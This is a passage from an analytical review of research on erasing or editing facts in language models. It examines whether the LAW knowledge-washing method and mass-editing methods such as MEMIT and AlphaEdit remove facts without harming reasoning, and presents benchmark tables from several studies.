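| $1.5\beta_0$ | 0% | 50.1% | 6.6% | 46.0% |
| 0.1 | 2.0% | 51.0% | 43.2% | 50.6% |
| 0.2 | 0.1% | 47.8% | 12.6% | 48.3% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 37.5% | 2.4% | 38.5% |

The paper's clearest success was on zsRE. At $1.2\beta_0$, the model could complete only one of the 1,212 facts it had known, and its average reasoning score had fallen by less than 0.2 points. That is nearly the best result selective erasure could achieve on this small set of facts and these benchmarks.

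A fixed budget of 0.2 also left one fact, but lowered the average by 3.2 points. The two updates erased the same number of facts but differed almost twentyfold in their side effects, so the number of facts alone doesn't determine the damage. The fixed budget of 0.5 shows this more clearly. No targeted fact remained at $1.5\beta_0$, yet at 0.5 the average fell to 37.5%, a loss of two fifths of the model's score above guessing, so the additional disturbance was destroying something other than the listed facts.

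The last CounterFact facts were hard to erase. Raising the budget from $1.05\beta_0$ to $1.5\beta_0$ erased about 225 more facts and lowered the reasoning score by three points. Even at 0.5, which badly damaged the model, about 90 facts remained. These results don't suggest any budget at which GPT2-XL would lose all of its CounterFact facts and keep its reasoning score.

Wang and colleagues infer from this damage that "MLP layers are critical for both knowledge storage and reasoning processes". In the same discussion, they say their experiments removed large amounts of knowledge "without compromising reasoning abilities", which matches the zsRE results but not the Wiki-Latest results. They are more accurate in their conclusion, where they say that LAW mostly maintains reasoning.

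### Did the benchmarks measure reasoning?

Wang and colleagues illustrate reasoning with a puzzle that compares a with c by way of b, but none of their benchmarks contains such tasks. The three benchmarks in the average require different amounts of outside knowledge, so it helps to look at them separately. The table gives the share of each model's score above chance that was lost after washing Wiki-Latest.

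| Benchmark | GPT2-XL, MEMIT | GPT2-XL, LAW | GPT-J, MEMIT | GPT-J, LAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 4% | 9% | 0.2% | 4% |
| HellaSwag | 3% | 9% | 0.6% | 4% |
| ARC-Easy | none (slight gain) | 5% | 9% | 7% |

The GPT-J results fit fairly well with the hypothesis that washing removes facts and spares reasoning. MEMIT barely changed the model's scores on LAMBADA and HellaSwag, and nearly all of the loss came on ARC-Easy, where questions require science facts. The drop in the average score could therefore reflect missing knowledge rather than weaker reasoning, which the average alone would not show.

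GPT2-XL shows the opposite. Its ARC-Easy score rose slightly after MEMIT, while its score on LAMBADA, the benchmark that needs the least outside knowledge, fell most. Missing science facts can't explain that drop, and it may not be a loss of reasoning either. MEMIT teaches the model to stop where it used to name an object, and LAW starts from MEMIT's update. If the model also became more likely to stop in ordinary passages, it would give less probability to the final word it has to predict in LAMBADA. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the washed models stopped early on LAMBADA, which would be an easy way to check this.

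The two models showed opposite patterns, so the average doesn't show which kind of ability suffered. GSM8K doesn't help much, even though its problems take several steps and supply their own facts, because neither model could do it before washing. Under the more lenient of two scoring rules, GPT2-XL initially solved about 27 of the 1,319 problems (2.05%) and GPT-J about 56 (4.25%). After LAW washed the Wiki-Latest facts from the models, they solved about 28 and 50.

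Wang and colleagues report standard errors for these scores, so we can estimate how large a loss the test could have detected. If we treat the scores before and after washing as independent, GPT2-XL would have had to lose about 14 of its 27 right answers, and GPT-J about 20 of its 56, before the drop could be distinguished from chance. A problem-by-problem comparison would be more sensitive, but they give only totals. Some of the right answers were probably lucky guesses. The stable GSM8K scores are therefore almost no evidence that multi-step reasoning survived, and another weight-removal experiment did damage arithmetic in OLMo-2, a newer model.

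After the washing, the two models in the LAW results remained nearly as good at choosing plausible continuations and predicting words from context. Neither model could reason through several steps even before it, so the results support a narrower claim than that reasoning was left intact.

### What share of its knowledge did the model lose?

If a model can still reason after losing most of its facts, that is strong evidence that reasoning doesn't depend on them. It is much less surprising if the model can still reason after losing a tiny fraction of them, and a language model can hold far more than twenty thousand facts.

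The usual way to measure storage is in bits. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on invented biographies, so that they knew exactly how much information the text contained. A well-trained model stored about 2 bits per parameter, provided that it met each fact about a thousand times in training. At that rate GPT2-XL could store about 3 billion bits. For a rough estimate, suppose that one fact takes 100 bits. The share of capacity taken up by the facts that LAW silenced is then

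$$\frac{21{,}700 \text{ facts}\times 100 \text{ bits}}{1.5\times10^9 \text{ parameters}\times 2 \text{ bits}} \approx 0.07\%$$

For GPT-J it is about 0.03%. Counting all the known Wiki-Latest facts, including those that survived, still gives less than 0.1% for GPT2-XL.

A hundred bits per fact is probably too high, which makes the share look larger than it is. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, a birth date is one of 67,200 possibilities and takes 16 bits, while a university is one of 300 and takes 8. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which reuses the same kind of data, puts a whole six-attribute biography at about 47.6 bits without the name, or about 8 bits per attribute. Storing a real fact also requires identifying its subject among millions of others, but even a subject and an object drawn from ten million entities each, plus one of a thousand relations, would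 take only about 56 bits.

The capacity per parameter is less certain. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-style models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so any improvement in prediction has to come from memory. They measured about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits. Real training is less favourable than either experiment. Allen-Zhu and Li found that capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared only a hundred times in training. When they also added seven times as much junk as useful text, the capacity for useful facts fell by a further factor of 20.

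| Assumptions | GPT2-XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits per parameter, 8 bits per fact | 0.006% | 0.002% |
| 3.6 bits per parameter, 100 bits per fact | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| 2 bits per parameter, 100 bits per fact | 0.07% | 0.03% |
| 1 bit per parameter, 100 bits per fact | 0.14% | 0.06% |
| 0.05 bits per parameter (rare facts in junk text), 100 bits per fact | 2.9% | 1.2% |

In the newest work, *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) conclude that language models may hold substantially more information than earlier estimates suggest. They searched for the smallest one-layer transformer that could memorise a given number of random triples perfectly, tuning the training settings for every size and allowing up to 40,000 passes over the data. The width they needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, up to 49,920 facts, so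 capacity grew exponentially with width.

That would make the washed share even smaller, but I would not estimate it for GPT2-XL. Nobody trains a large model by showing it each fact 40,000 times, and exponential growth can't continue indefinitely when each weight has a finite number of bits. The result also excludes the embedding table, the list of token vectors, which grew with the number of entities in these experiments.

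All of these estimates use a model's storage capacity as the denominator, rather than the amount it actually stores. They also treat all of that capacity as room for facts, although some must hold grammar, style and everything else the model has learnt. If only a hundredth of GPT2-XL's 3-billion-bit capacity held facts of this kind, the washed share would be about 7%.

A second estimate of the share doesn't use bits. Wang and colleagues processed a million triples out of about 16 million and found 26,896 that GPT2-XL had learned. If the remaining triples are similar, GPT2-XL has learned about 430,000 of the facts in that source, and LAW silenced 5% of them. This estimate is also uncertain, because the million triples may not have been a random sample, the rewriting step discarded two thirds of them, and an earlier version of the paper gives the total as 392 million triples, which would reduce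 the share to 0.2%.

The bit counts and the sampling estimate differ widely, but by either measure the model still had at least nine tenths of its factual knowledge when its reasoning was tested. The experiments show what happens when a model loses a small fraction of its facts, but they can't show whether its reasoning would survive losing most of them.

### Were the facts removed or only suppressed?

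When a model stops giving an answer, unlearning researchers distinguish between forgetting, in which the information is gone from its weights, and suppression, in which the information remains there but no longer reaches the output. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) treats this distinction as one of the field's basic concepts and notes that knowledge in language models is spread across many parameters.

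An edit to one layer can suppress a fact that other layers still support. Suppose that four layers each add 2 to the score of "Toorak" as the completion of "James Gobbo resides in", for a total of 8, and that the next best word scores 5. Deleting the fact from one layer would lower the total to 6, and the model would still answer "Toorak". To change the answer by altering that layer alone, the edit has to make the layer lower the score. If the layer now adds $-4$, the total is 2 and the model no longer answers "Toorak", even though the other three layers still add 2 each.

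Suppose those three layers use the same weights for facts and for reasoning, so that removing either would harm the other. Because the edit doesn't touch those layers, an experimenter would still see lost facts and a high reasoning score. A high score after suppression is therefore compatible with facts and reasoning being either separable or inseparable, whereas a high score after real removal would be evidence that they are separable.

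Given its design, LAW may suppress facts rather than erase them. It changes only a few MLP layers (six in GPT-J if it uses the same ones as MEMIT) and leaves the attention layers unchanged, although attention heads also encode facts. Its objective rewards a large change in output, which could come from a new signal that overpowers the old one. Wang and colleagues describe the targeted knowledge as "no longer accessible", which would be true whether it was erased or suppressed.

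The paper's best evidence on whether washing deleted the facts comes from reworded prompts. If the facts were deleted, a reworded prompt should recover them no better than the original prompt does. Rewording sometimes fails even on an intact model, so the fair comparison is between scores on reworded prompts before and after washing.

| Facts and model | Reworded prompts answered before | After LAW | Share of the score that survived | Share that survived with the original prompts |
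|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE, GPT2-XL | 67.9% | 1.4% | 2% | 0.5% |
| zsRE, GPT-J | 69.7% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0% or 4.5% |
| CounterFact, GPT2-XL | 46.3% | 12.7% | 28% | 11% |
| CounterFact, GPT-J | 50.6% | 14.9% | 29% | 3% or 9% |

(GPT-J has alternative figures because the main results and the appendix conflict.) On zsRE, the facts stayed lost when the prompts were reworded. On CounterFact, the model kept well over a quarter of its score on reworded prompts, about three times the share it kept on the original prompts. Part of the apparent erasure therefore depended on the wording. A plausible reason is that LAW takes its keys from the last token of the prompt, so a reworded prompt can give the layer a key that the update didn't target. Wang and colleagues don't report this test for Wiki-Latest, the only set with tens of thousands of known facts.

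Rewording is also a fairly weak test. A stricter one would check whether training the washed model briefly on some of the erased facts brings back the others, or whether the old answers are still present in the model's internal vectors, but the experiments include neither.

A model may still be able to infer an erased fact from related facts. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) argues that current unlearning methods are mostly superficial because they ignore these related facts. Conversely, the count of known facts can include answers the model only guessed. For example, one of the Wiki-Latest prompts asks which language Yago Fernando da Silva speaks and writes, and a model could guess "Portuguese" from the name without having stored a fact about him. Morris and colleagues point out that producing a string does not prove that a model memorised it. To wash away such an answer, an update would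 have to disturb a general association between names and languages, which is closer to reasoning than to a stored triple.

GPT2-XL also became somewhat worse at recalling facts that were not meant to be erased. On a thousand other facts from Wikipedia, its overlap with the right answers fell 13%, from 0.085 to 0.074, after LAW washed Wiki-Latest. MEMIT lowered it about as much, to 0.075. Washing zsRE with LAW did not change it. On prompts close in form to the erased facts, the scores moved slightly in both directions, but they started so low (between 0.015 and 0.067) that damage would have been hard to detect.

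### Evidence from newer models

Wang and colleagues address concerns about unrelated knowledge with the tests just described. They accept that a washed model may make up a wrong answer in place of the erased one, and suggest that later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead. They say they chose GPT2-XL and GPT-J because the software they built on supports only those two models well. They don't try to fix MEMIT's poor results on Llama-2-7B, which they say would require "significant adjustments unrelated to our proposed method". But LAW starts from MEMIT's update, so a model that MEMIT can't edit well is a problem for LAW too.

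Nobody seems to have published a replication of LAW on a newer model. The nearest test is *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used editing methods to replace answers with a refusal such as "I don't know". It targeted just 40 facts about the world on Llama-2-7B and measured how much of the right answer appeared in the model's output. This score was 0.82 before the edits. A good method should lower it for the 40 targeted facts and leave it high for the rest.

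| Method on Llama-2-7B | Targeted facts | Other facts |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.76 |

MEMIT left the model unable to answer anything. AlphaEdit is a later version of MEMIT designed to keep its changes away from directions that other knowledge uses. It erased nearly as much as MEMIT and preserved most of the rest. WISE, which keeps its edits in a separate side memory, preserved even more but erased less.

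MEMIT destroyed Llama-2 when erasing 40 facts, although it had washed nearly 19,000 from GPT2-XL with a drop of less than a point. The number of facts can't explain this. The new answer was a whole sentence instead of a single marker, the model was different, and Li and colleagues attribute the failure to MEMIT's weakness over long sequences of edits. When they merged several questions into one and gave the merged question a single refusal, MEMIT outperformed all the unlearning methods they tested. The collapse therefore came from how they had applied MEMIT, and was not an inevitable result of erasing facts from Llama-2. They scored the models on factual questions, so their comparison doesn't show what happened to reasoning.

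*KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) was a much broader study, testing 13 models of 1 to 123 billion parameters from families such as Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Mistral, with up to 10,000 training samples per intervention. It used AlphaEdit for editing and ReLearn for unlearning. Editing worked with little data but made the models less stable on unfamiliar and adversarial questions, whereas unlearning changed the targeted knowledge less and preserved general performance better. However, both interventions redirected each fact to a new answer, so the models had to learn new answers as well as lose the old ones.

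## How much general ability do models lose in other mass-editing studies?

Most researchers who change facts in bulk want a model to give new answers, and some have damaged their models far more than Wang and colleagues did. A few edited models could no longer write a sentence, while others kept their benchmark scores through thousands of edits. Much of this variation comes from the choice of model, editing method and schedule, and some comes from the choice of test.

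### The 2024 findings

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, made successive edits to GPT2-XL and GPT-J, changing one fact from CounterFact at a time. To track what else each model lost, they tested it about every ten edits on four classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive or whether two sentences are paraphrases.

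With ROME, the decline had two phases. The models slowly forgot earlier edits and got a little worse at the tasks. Then a single edit made them fail every task and forget nearly all the earlier edits, and few new edits worked after that. This collapse came after about 100 to 1,000 edits, depending on the facts edited.

A single edit, not accumulated damage, caused the sudden collapse. When Gupta and colleagues applied that edit to a fresh copy of the model, it broke that copy too. Such "disabling edits" moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as a normal edit did. MEMIT, which spreads each change over several layers, produced no disabling edits. Under MEMIT, GPT-J held its scores until it collapsed after about 1,400 edits. GPT2-XL declined gradually and stopped recognising paraphrases long before its general collapse.

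Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, used harder tests and newer models. They also edited mostly one fact at a time, again with CounterFact. Besides ROME and MEMIT, they tried PMET, a relative of MEMIT, and MEND, which trains a small extra network to produce the weight changes. Their tests included MMLU, GSM8K, BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) and CommonsenseQA (everyday questions with five options). The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B.

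| Method and number of edits | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.4% | 40.0% | 59.2% |
| ROME, 20 | 44.2% | 14.9% | 38.2% | 56.3% |
| ROME, 50 | 27.0% | 4.2% | 28.4% | 20.3% |
| ROME, 100 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 0% | 0% |
| MEMIT, 50 | 45.7% | 15.1% | 39.3% | 59.1% |
| MEMIT, 100 | 44.3% | 9.9% | 37.7% | 53.7% |
| MEMIT, 500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PMET, 1,000 | 45.7% | 13.2% | 39.2% | 58.2% |
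| MEND, 1,000 | 45.7% | 16.0% | 39.8% | 58.6% |

Li and colleagues concluded that most methods tolerate only a few dozen edits. They then made 10,000 sequential edits with ROME, MEMIT and PMET, and the models answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters, which the researchers call the muting effect.

In one of their examples, a program has 60 downloads in its first month, three times as many in its second, and 30% fewer than that in its third. The unedited Llama-2-7B correctly gives the total as 366. After 50 MEMIT edits, the model still works out 180 and 126 correctly, but it leaves the first month out of the sum and answers 306. After 100 MEMIT edits, it stops at 126. After 50 ROME edits, it multiplies 3 by 3 and answers 9. In this problem, the model could still do the arithmetic after it had lost track of which steps were needed. This is only one problem, though, and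 the model's overall GSM8K score had not fallen after 50 MEMIT edits.

The nearly flat results for PMET and MEND call for some caution, because a method that fails to insert its facts may also do no harm. Li and colleagues did not report how many edits succeeded alongside these scores. PMET also did far worse on Mistral-7B, where every score was zero after 20 edits. Gupta and colleagues found that MEND could not make repeated edits to GPT-J and that the model's task scores dropped suddenly.

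Two of Li and colleagues' broader conclusions have weak support. They report that instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training to follow requests, decline more slowly. That was true of Llama-2 under MEMIT, but 100 MEMIT edits reduced the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B to zero on all four tests, while the base version still scored 25% on MMLU. They also report, based on the Pythia family, that larger models suffer fewer side effects. Those models scored between 24% and 28% on MMLU before any edits, which is about what guessing gives, so their scores had little room to fall. The MEMIT results for the 2.8-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter versions are also identical to four decimal places in every cell, which must be a copying error.

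### Reasoning models and newer editors

A model trained to write out long chains of reasoning is a better test of separability than GPT2-XL, because it has much more reasoning ability to lose. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) edited one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one fact at a time. They then tested it on five sets of competition mathematics problems and three broader benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (198 difficult science questions), the Challenge set of ARC, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. One of the editing methods, RECT, is a variant of ROME that restricts how much the weights change.

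| Method | Mathematics average, 10 edits | Mathematics average, 100 edits | Broader average, 10 edits | Broader average, 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 50.7% | 0% | 49.1% | 0% |
| RECT | 45.1% | 0.03% | 50.4% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 53.9% | 53.1% | 53.1% | 52.9% |
| MEND | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Before editing, the averages were 53.5% and 54.2%. RECT's loss after ten edits is probably overstated. Its score on AMC, one of the mathematics sets, is 33.02%, the same as its score on another, AIME 2024, although the unedited model scored 68.67% on AMC. On the other four sets, RECT lost only about 1.6 points. The results after 100 edits don't have a similar problem, and by then both ROME and RECT had destroyed the model.

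A model edited with AlphaEdit lost 0.35 points on mathematics after 100 edits. This result fits poorly with Ren and colleagues' statement in the abstract that methods of this type "consistently damage core LLM capabilities". They derive the damage from the geometry of a model's internal vectors, but accept that such methods may work under carefully constrained conditions.

AlphaEdit preserved the model's ability to solve mathematics problems, but the model didn't take in most of the new facts, so the result is less impressive than the reasoning scores alone suggest. When Ren and colleagues questioned the edited reasoning model, it gave only 46% of the new answers. Supplying the facts in the prompt through a retrieval system, with no change to the weights, gave 90%. The edited model sometimes reasoned its way from a new answer to a different one. For example, one edit made Dagobert, a Frankish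 king, the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth. The model's reasoning began with "Dagobert?" but settled on another Frankish king, Clovis I.

Developers of new editing methods regularly report that older ones collapse. In *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026), the general abilities of LLaMA3-8B fluctuate and decline under earlier methods, while the new method, MOSE, preserves them. Eight months later, MOSE was one of the methods that failed in *ManiEdit* (2026), which inserted facts as free text into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model's scores on three language-understanding tasks fell to nearly zero after 100 edits with RECT or another editor, AnyEdit, and by 500 edits with MOSE. With ManiEdit, they stayed close to those of the original model.

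The two tests of MOSE used different models and different kinds of fact, so they don't contradict each other. They do suggest that any claim of preserved ability should be read as applying only to the setting tested, particularly when it comes from the method's designers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the largest such claim in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, where they report that shielding the strongest directions of the weight matrices substantially preserved general abilities at up to 20,000 sequential edits.

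### Damage that a stable MMLU score can hide

General benchmarks easily reveal when a model has collapsed. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) looked for damage in models that still did well on such a benchmark. It examined how models choose between their stored knowledge and a document from a search system that contradicts it, a choice many deployed models have to make.

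Anand made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using CounterFact, and then asked about facts that none of the edits had touched. For each question $q$ the model also read a passage $c$. The measurement compares the answer the unedited model remembered, $y_{mem}$, with a rival answer, $y_{alt}$:

$$M(q,c) = \log P(y_{alt} \mid q, c) - \log P(y_{mem} \mid q, c)$$

A positive $M$ means the model leans towards the rival, and a large absolute value means it is confident. The passage could agree with the model's memory, report a genuine update, make a plain false claim, or make a false claim with an unsupported appeal to authority. A good model should accept the update and reject the false claims. The main results use 174 questions that the unedited model had answered confidently and correctly under three prompt wordings.

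Averages hide the effect because some questions shift towards the rival and others away from it. Anand therefore measures whether the model is still more confident in its right decisions than in its wrong ones. The score is the area under the curve of the model's error rate as it answers only its most confident cases at first and then gradually more of them, with a lower area being better.

To see how this differs from accuracy, suppose a model makes four decisions and gets one wrong. If the wrong one is its least confident decision, the error rates over its one, two, three and four most confident decisions are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, which average about 0.06. If the wrong one is its most confident decision, the rates are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which average about 0.52. Accuracy is 75% in both cases, but the model would be safe to use with a rule to stay silent when unsure only in the first case.

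Anand compared MEMIT and AlphaEdit with LoRA, a training method that adds small trainable matrices to the existing weights, and with random changes to the weights. One random change was the same size as a real edit. Others were applied at five strengths to show how much harm to expect from general damage alone.

| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | Perplexity | Rise in error area |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.75% | 9.8 | 0 |
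| Random noise, same size as an edit | 62.50% | 9.9 | 0.005 |
| LoRA, gentle settings | 62.75% | 29.0 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 60.50% | 11.5 | 0.102 |
| Random noise, strongest | 37.25% | 26.0 | 0.088 |
| AlphaEdit | 27.50% | 30.7 | 0.164 |

The strongest noise took 25 points off MMLU and MEMIT took off about two, yet MEMIT did slightly more harm to the model's judgement of evidence, so general damage can't account for the effect. The gentle LoRA left MMLU unchanged, but errors rose from 21.7% to 34.2% among the quarter of decisions the model was most confident about.

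An unchanged MMLU score is also only limited evidence that a model has kept its general ability. All of Anand's MMLU scores are multiples of 0.25%, which suggests a sample of 400 questions. The standard error for a sample that size is about 2.4 points, so a two-point loss could go unnoticed. The model answered 251 questions correctly both before and after the LoRA edits, but they may not have been the same 251. Its perplexity tripled after the edits, so the model had changed in some way that its MMLU score didn't reflect.

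Anand also saved the changes that MEMIT made to each of five layers and added them back to the original model in different combinations. No single layer's change had much effect, so checking the layers one by one would have missed the damage. Leaving out any one layer's change removed only about half of the full effect.

Anand tested whether the measurement predicts ordinary behaviour by having the models answer questions with three retrieved documents, one correct, one outdated and one deliberately misleading. Accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.4% after MEMIT and to 47.1% after the gentle LoRA. Every question came with conflicting documents, so the losses would probably be smaller in normal use. The effect also appeared in Mistral-7B, but its size varied threefold depending on the order of the edits.

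The edits changed how the models weighed a document against memory, even on facts that nobody had edited. That task is closer to reasoning than to recall. Wang and colleagues didn't run a comparable test on their washed models, and their benchmarks could have stayed stable despite this kind of damage.

### Edit success in a broken model

Anand tested five model-method combinations using published settings. After 1,000 edits, three were at chance on MMLU: AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5 (27.5%), MEMIT on Mistral-7B (24.25%) and a more aggressive LoRA on Mistral-7B (21.25%). Edit success stayed at 1.00 throughout, and the usual check on neighbouring facts showed nothing unusual.

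A broken model can still pass the usual test of whether an edit succeeded. Gupta and colleagues define an edit as successful if the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one. Probabilities of 0.0002 for the new object and 0.0001 for the old one would count as a success, even though the model will almost certainly output something else. Ren and colleagues instead let the model write an answer and checked whether it was right. By that standard, MEMIT's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 71% after 500 edits to zero after 1,000.

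Even in a model that is otherwise undamaged, an edit may not carry over to a different phrasing. Gupta and colleagues edited facts phrased as questions, the format zsRE uses, and then had the model complete sentences about the same facts. It failed to give the new answer about 70% of the time.

### Why the studies disagree about AlphaEdit

Ren and colleagues found AlphaEdit nearly harmless, while Anand found that it reduced a model to guessing. The number of edits explains most of this conflict. Ren and colleagues tested reasoning after 100 edits, and Anand also found no loss at that point, with MMLU scores of 62.5%, 63.0% and 63.25% for three different edit orders. The collapse in Anand's tests came somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits.

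MMLU scores did not collapse in every run. Applying the same 1,000 edits in three different orders gave scores of 27.5%, 24.5% and 51.75%. Two further runs, labelled "b50" and "b200" and probably using batches of 50 and 200 edits, gave 22.75% and 57.5%, so batch size seems to matter as well as order.

The model matters at least as much. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the original AlphaEdit experiments on Llama3-8B, GPT2-XL and GPT-J and obtained nearly the same editing scores. When they continued to 10,000 edits, performance was stable up to 3,000 and degraded after about 5,000. The method's advantage carried over unevenly to newer model families. Ren and colleagues got usable results on Llama-3.1-8B but almost none on Llama-2-7B or Mistral-7B after sequential edits. Even on Llama-3.1-8B, changing one setting from 1 to 10 raised the share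 of successful edits from 37% to 67%.

The loss also depends on the text that the editing method uses to determine what to preserve. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, made 20,000 edits to Qwen3-8B with AlphaEdit in the batch setting. The edited model scored 10.9% on GSM8K when this text came from Wikipedia and 79.9% when the model had generated it.

| Study | Model | AlphaEdit edits | Outcome |
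|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 100 | Mathematics 53.5% to 53.1% |
| Anand | Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | MMLU 62.75% to between 62.5% and 63.25% |
| Anand | Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000, three orders | MMLU 62.75% to between 24.5% and 51.75% |
| Suresh and Hariharan | Several | Up to 10,000 | Stable to 3,000, worse after about 5,000 |
| Kwon and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 20,000 in the batch setting | GSM8K at 10.9% or 79.9% |

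To save time, Anand used 20,000 text samples instead of the usual 100,000 to estimate which directions ordinary text uses, which may have hurt AlphaEdit in particular. Anand argues that the comparison with MEMIT is still fair because both methods use the same estimate. But AlphaEdit confines its changes to directions that look unused in that estimate, whereas MEMIT only penalises changes in the other directions, so an error in the estimate could affect the two methods differently.

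MEMIT's breaking point varies just as much. GPT-J withstood about 1,400 single edits, Llama-2-7B broke between 100 and 500, and Mistral-7B broke between 50 and 100. Ren and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed between 500 and 1,000 edits in one experiment and between 100 and 500 in another. Wang and colleagues tested washing on GPT2-XL and GPT-J, the models for which MEMIT's designers originally tuned it, which may partly explain the mild losses they found.

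### Is a uniform decline evidence of entanglement?

Li and colleagues concluded that editing affects different abilities "to a roughly equivalent extent". This looks like evidence of entanglement. If editing facts harms arithmetic about as much as it harms other abilities, arithmetic and facts might well share weights.

Much of the uniformity, however, comes from rows of zeros, which mean that the models gave no usable answers. Li and colleagues had the models write out their answers. A model that had lost all its knowledge but could still follow the format would guess, scoring about 25% on MMLU and 20% on CommonsenseQA. A model that prints random characters fails an arithmetic test whether or not the weights that do arithmetic are intact. The edits could therefore produce the same zeros even if facts and reasoning were entirely separate, by breaking something both need, such as the ability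 to produce text.

The scores from just before a collapse are more informative. After 100 MEMIT edits, Llama-2-7B had lost 3% of its MMLU score and 32% of its GSM8K score, which fell from about 190 solved problems to 130. Taken at face value, this means editing facts hurt reasoning much more than knowledge.

But a small drop in accuracy also lowers GSM8K scores more than MMLU scores, because a GSM8K problem needs several correct steps in a row, while an MMLU question needs only one letter. If the edits made each step about 7% less likely to succeed, the model would keep $0.93^5$, or about 70%, of its score on five-step GSM8K problems, close to the 68% it actually kept. On MMLU, it kept 92% of its score above guessing, close to the 93% expected from a single step. A small, uniform loss could therefore produce both results without any special damage to reasoning.

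Kwon and colleagues have evidence that is harder to explain this way. They made 2,000 edits to OLMo-2 with MEMIT in the batch setting and changed only the protected text, from Wikipedia to a sample of OLMo-2's original training data.

| Protected text | HellaSwag | MMLU | Writing code | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 77.6% | 52.7% | 14.0% | 35.2% |
| Original training mix | 77.4% | 55.2% | 23.8% | 48.5% |

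With Wikipedia as the protected text, the model scored 13 points lower on GSM8K and no lower on HellaSwag. Kwon and colleagues describe the general pattern as a collapse of mathematics and code while encyclopedic recall survives. Someone erasing facts would want the reverse. The pattern also suggests that these abilities are partly separate, because an edit can damage one and largely spare another. The second row shows that much of the loss could be avoided with the same number of edits, though those edits were somewhat weaker.

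This comparison raises some doubt about the washing results. Wang and colleagues also protected Wikipedia text, and their reasoning average includes HellaSwag, whose scores did not show the difference here. GSM8K scores did show it, but GPT2-XL and GPT-J could barely solve any GSM8K problems even before washing.

A loss of reasoning would be good evidence of entanglement, rather than of a general collapse, if it grew with the number of changed facts, occurred in a model that still wrote fluently, and persisted under better editing methods. The losses in these studies vary too much with the method to qualify.

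### Inserting false facts and deleting true ones

Nearly all of these experiments insert false facts, whereas washing doesn't require the model to give a new answer. CounterFact pairs true statements with false replacements, such as a different city as the capital of France. The datasets that Ren and colleagues used serve the same purpose, and the unedited Llama-3.1-8B gave the target answer to fewer than 3% of their zsRE prompts.

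The damage from inserting facts is an imperfect guide to the damage from deleting them. An inserted fact has to override the model's existing answer, and it may contradict other facts stored in the model. If an edit places the Space Needle in Paris, the model still has thousands of associations that place it in Seattle. Deleting the original fact leaves a gap but creates no such contradiction.

One of Anand's controls shows how much the inserted content can matter. It used MEMIT to make 1,000 edits to the same subjects as the normal run, but shuffled the false objects among the facts. MMLU was 60.5% after the normal edits and 28.25%, close to guessing, after the shuffled ones. CounterFact's false objects normally suit the question, so one city replaces another, but shuffling can put a language where the sentence needs a city. Anand blames these incoherent pairings for the collapse. Whatever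 the exact cause, the number of changed facts can't explain the 32-point difference, because it was the same in both runs.

It is hard to predict from these results what effect the end-of-text marker would have. When MEMIT is used for washing, it gives every fact the same new object, which might be less harmful than learning 1,000 different ones. But a sentence that stops after "resides in" is also an incoherent pairing. LAW inherits whatever harm the marker does, so in that respect it resembles these editing experiments more than the word "washing" suggests.

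Methods that don't supply a new answer can also damage a model's general ability. FT-UL and SeUL, which only make the old text less likely, left GPT2-XL and GPT-J performing no better than guessing.

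## Does the damage come from losing facts or from the way the weights are changed?

Suppose two methods change the same thousand facts in copies of one model, and only one copy can still reason afterwards. Losing the old facts can't explain the damage, because both copies lost them. The comparison is fair only if both methods change the facts equally well.

Some damage has little to do with how many facts are edited. Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested a method called KN, which finds individual neurons linked to a fact and alters their weights. A single KN edit brought LLaMA-1's scores to nearly zero on every task they tried, including arithmetic and summarising. It isn't plausible that all of those tasks depended on one fact.

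*Navigating the Dual Facets* (Lin, Beigi and colleagues, 2024) tested GRACE, a method that leaves the weights unchanged and stores new answers in a separate lookup table. After 100 edits, Llama-2-7B gave 99.8% of the new answers and scored exactly as before on eight benchmarks. But it gave the new answer to only 30.2% of reworded questions, so GRACE had mostly changed the response to particular prompts.

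### One joint update or many successive ones

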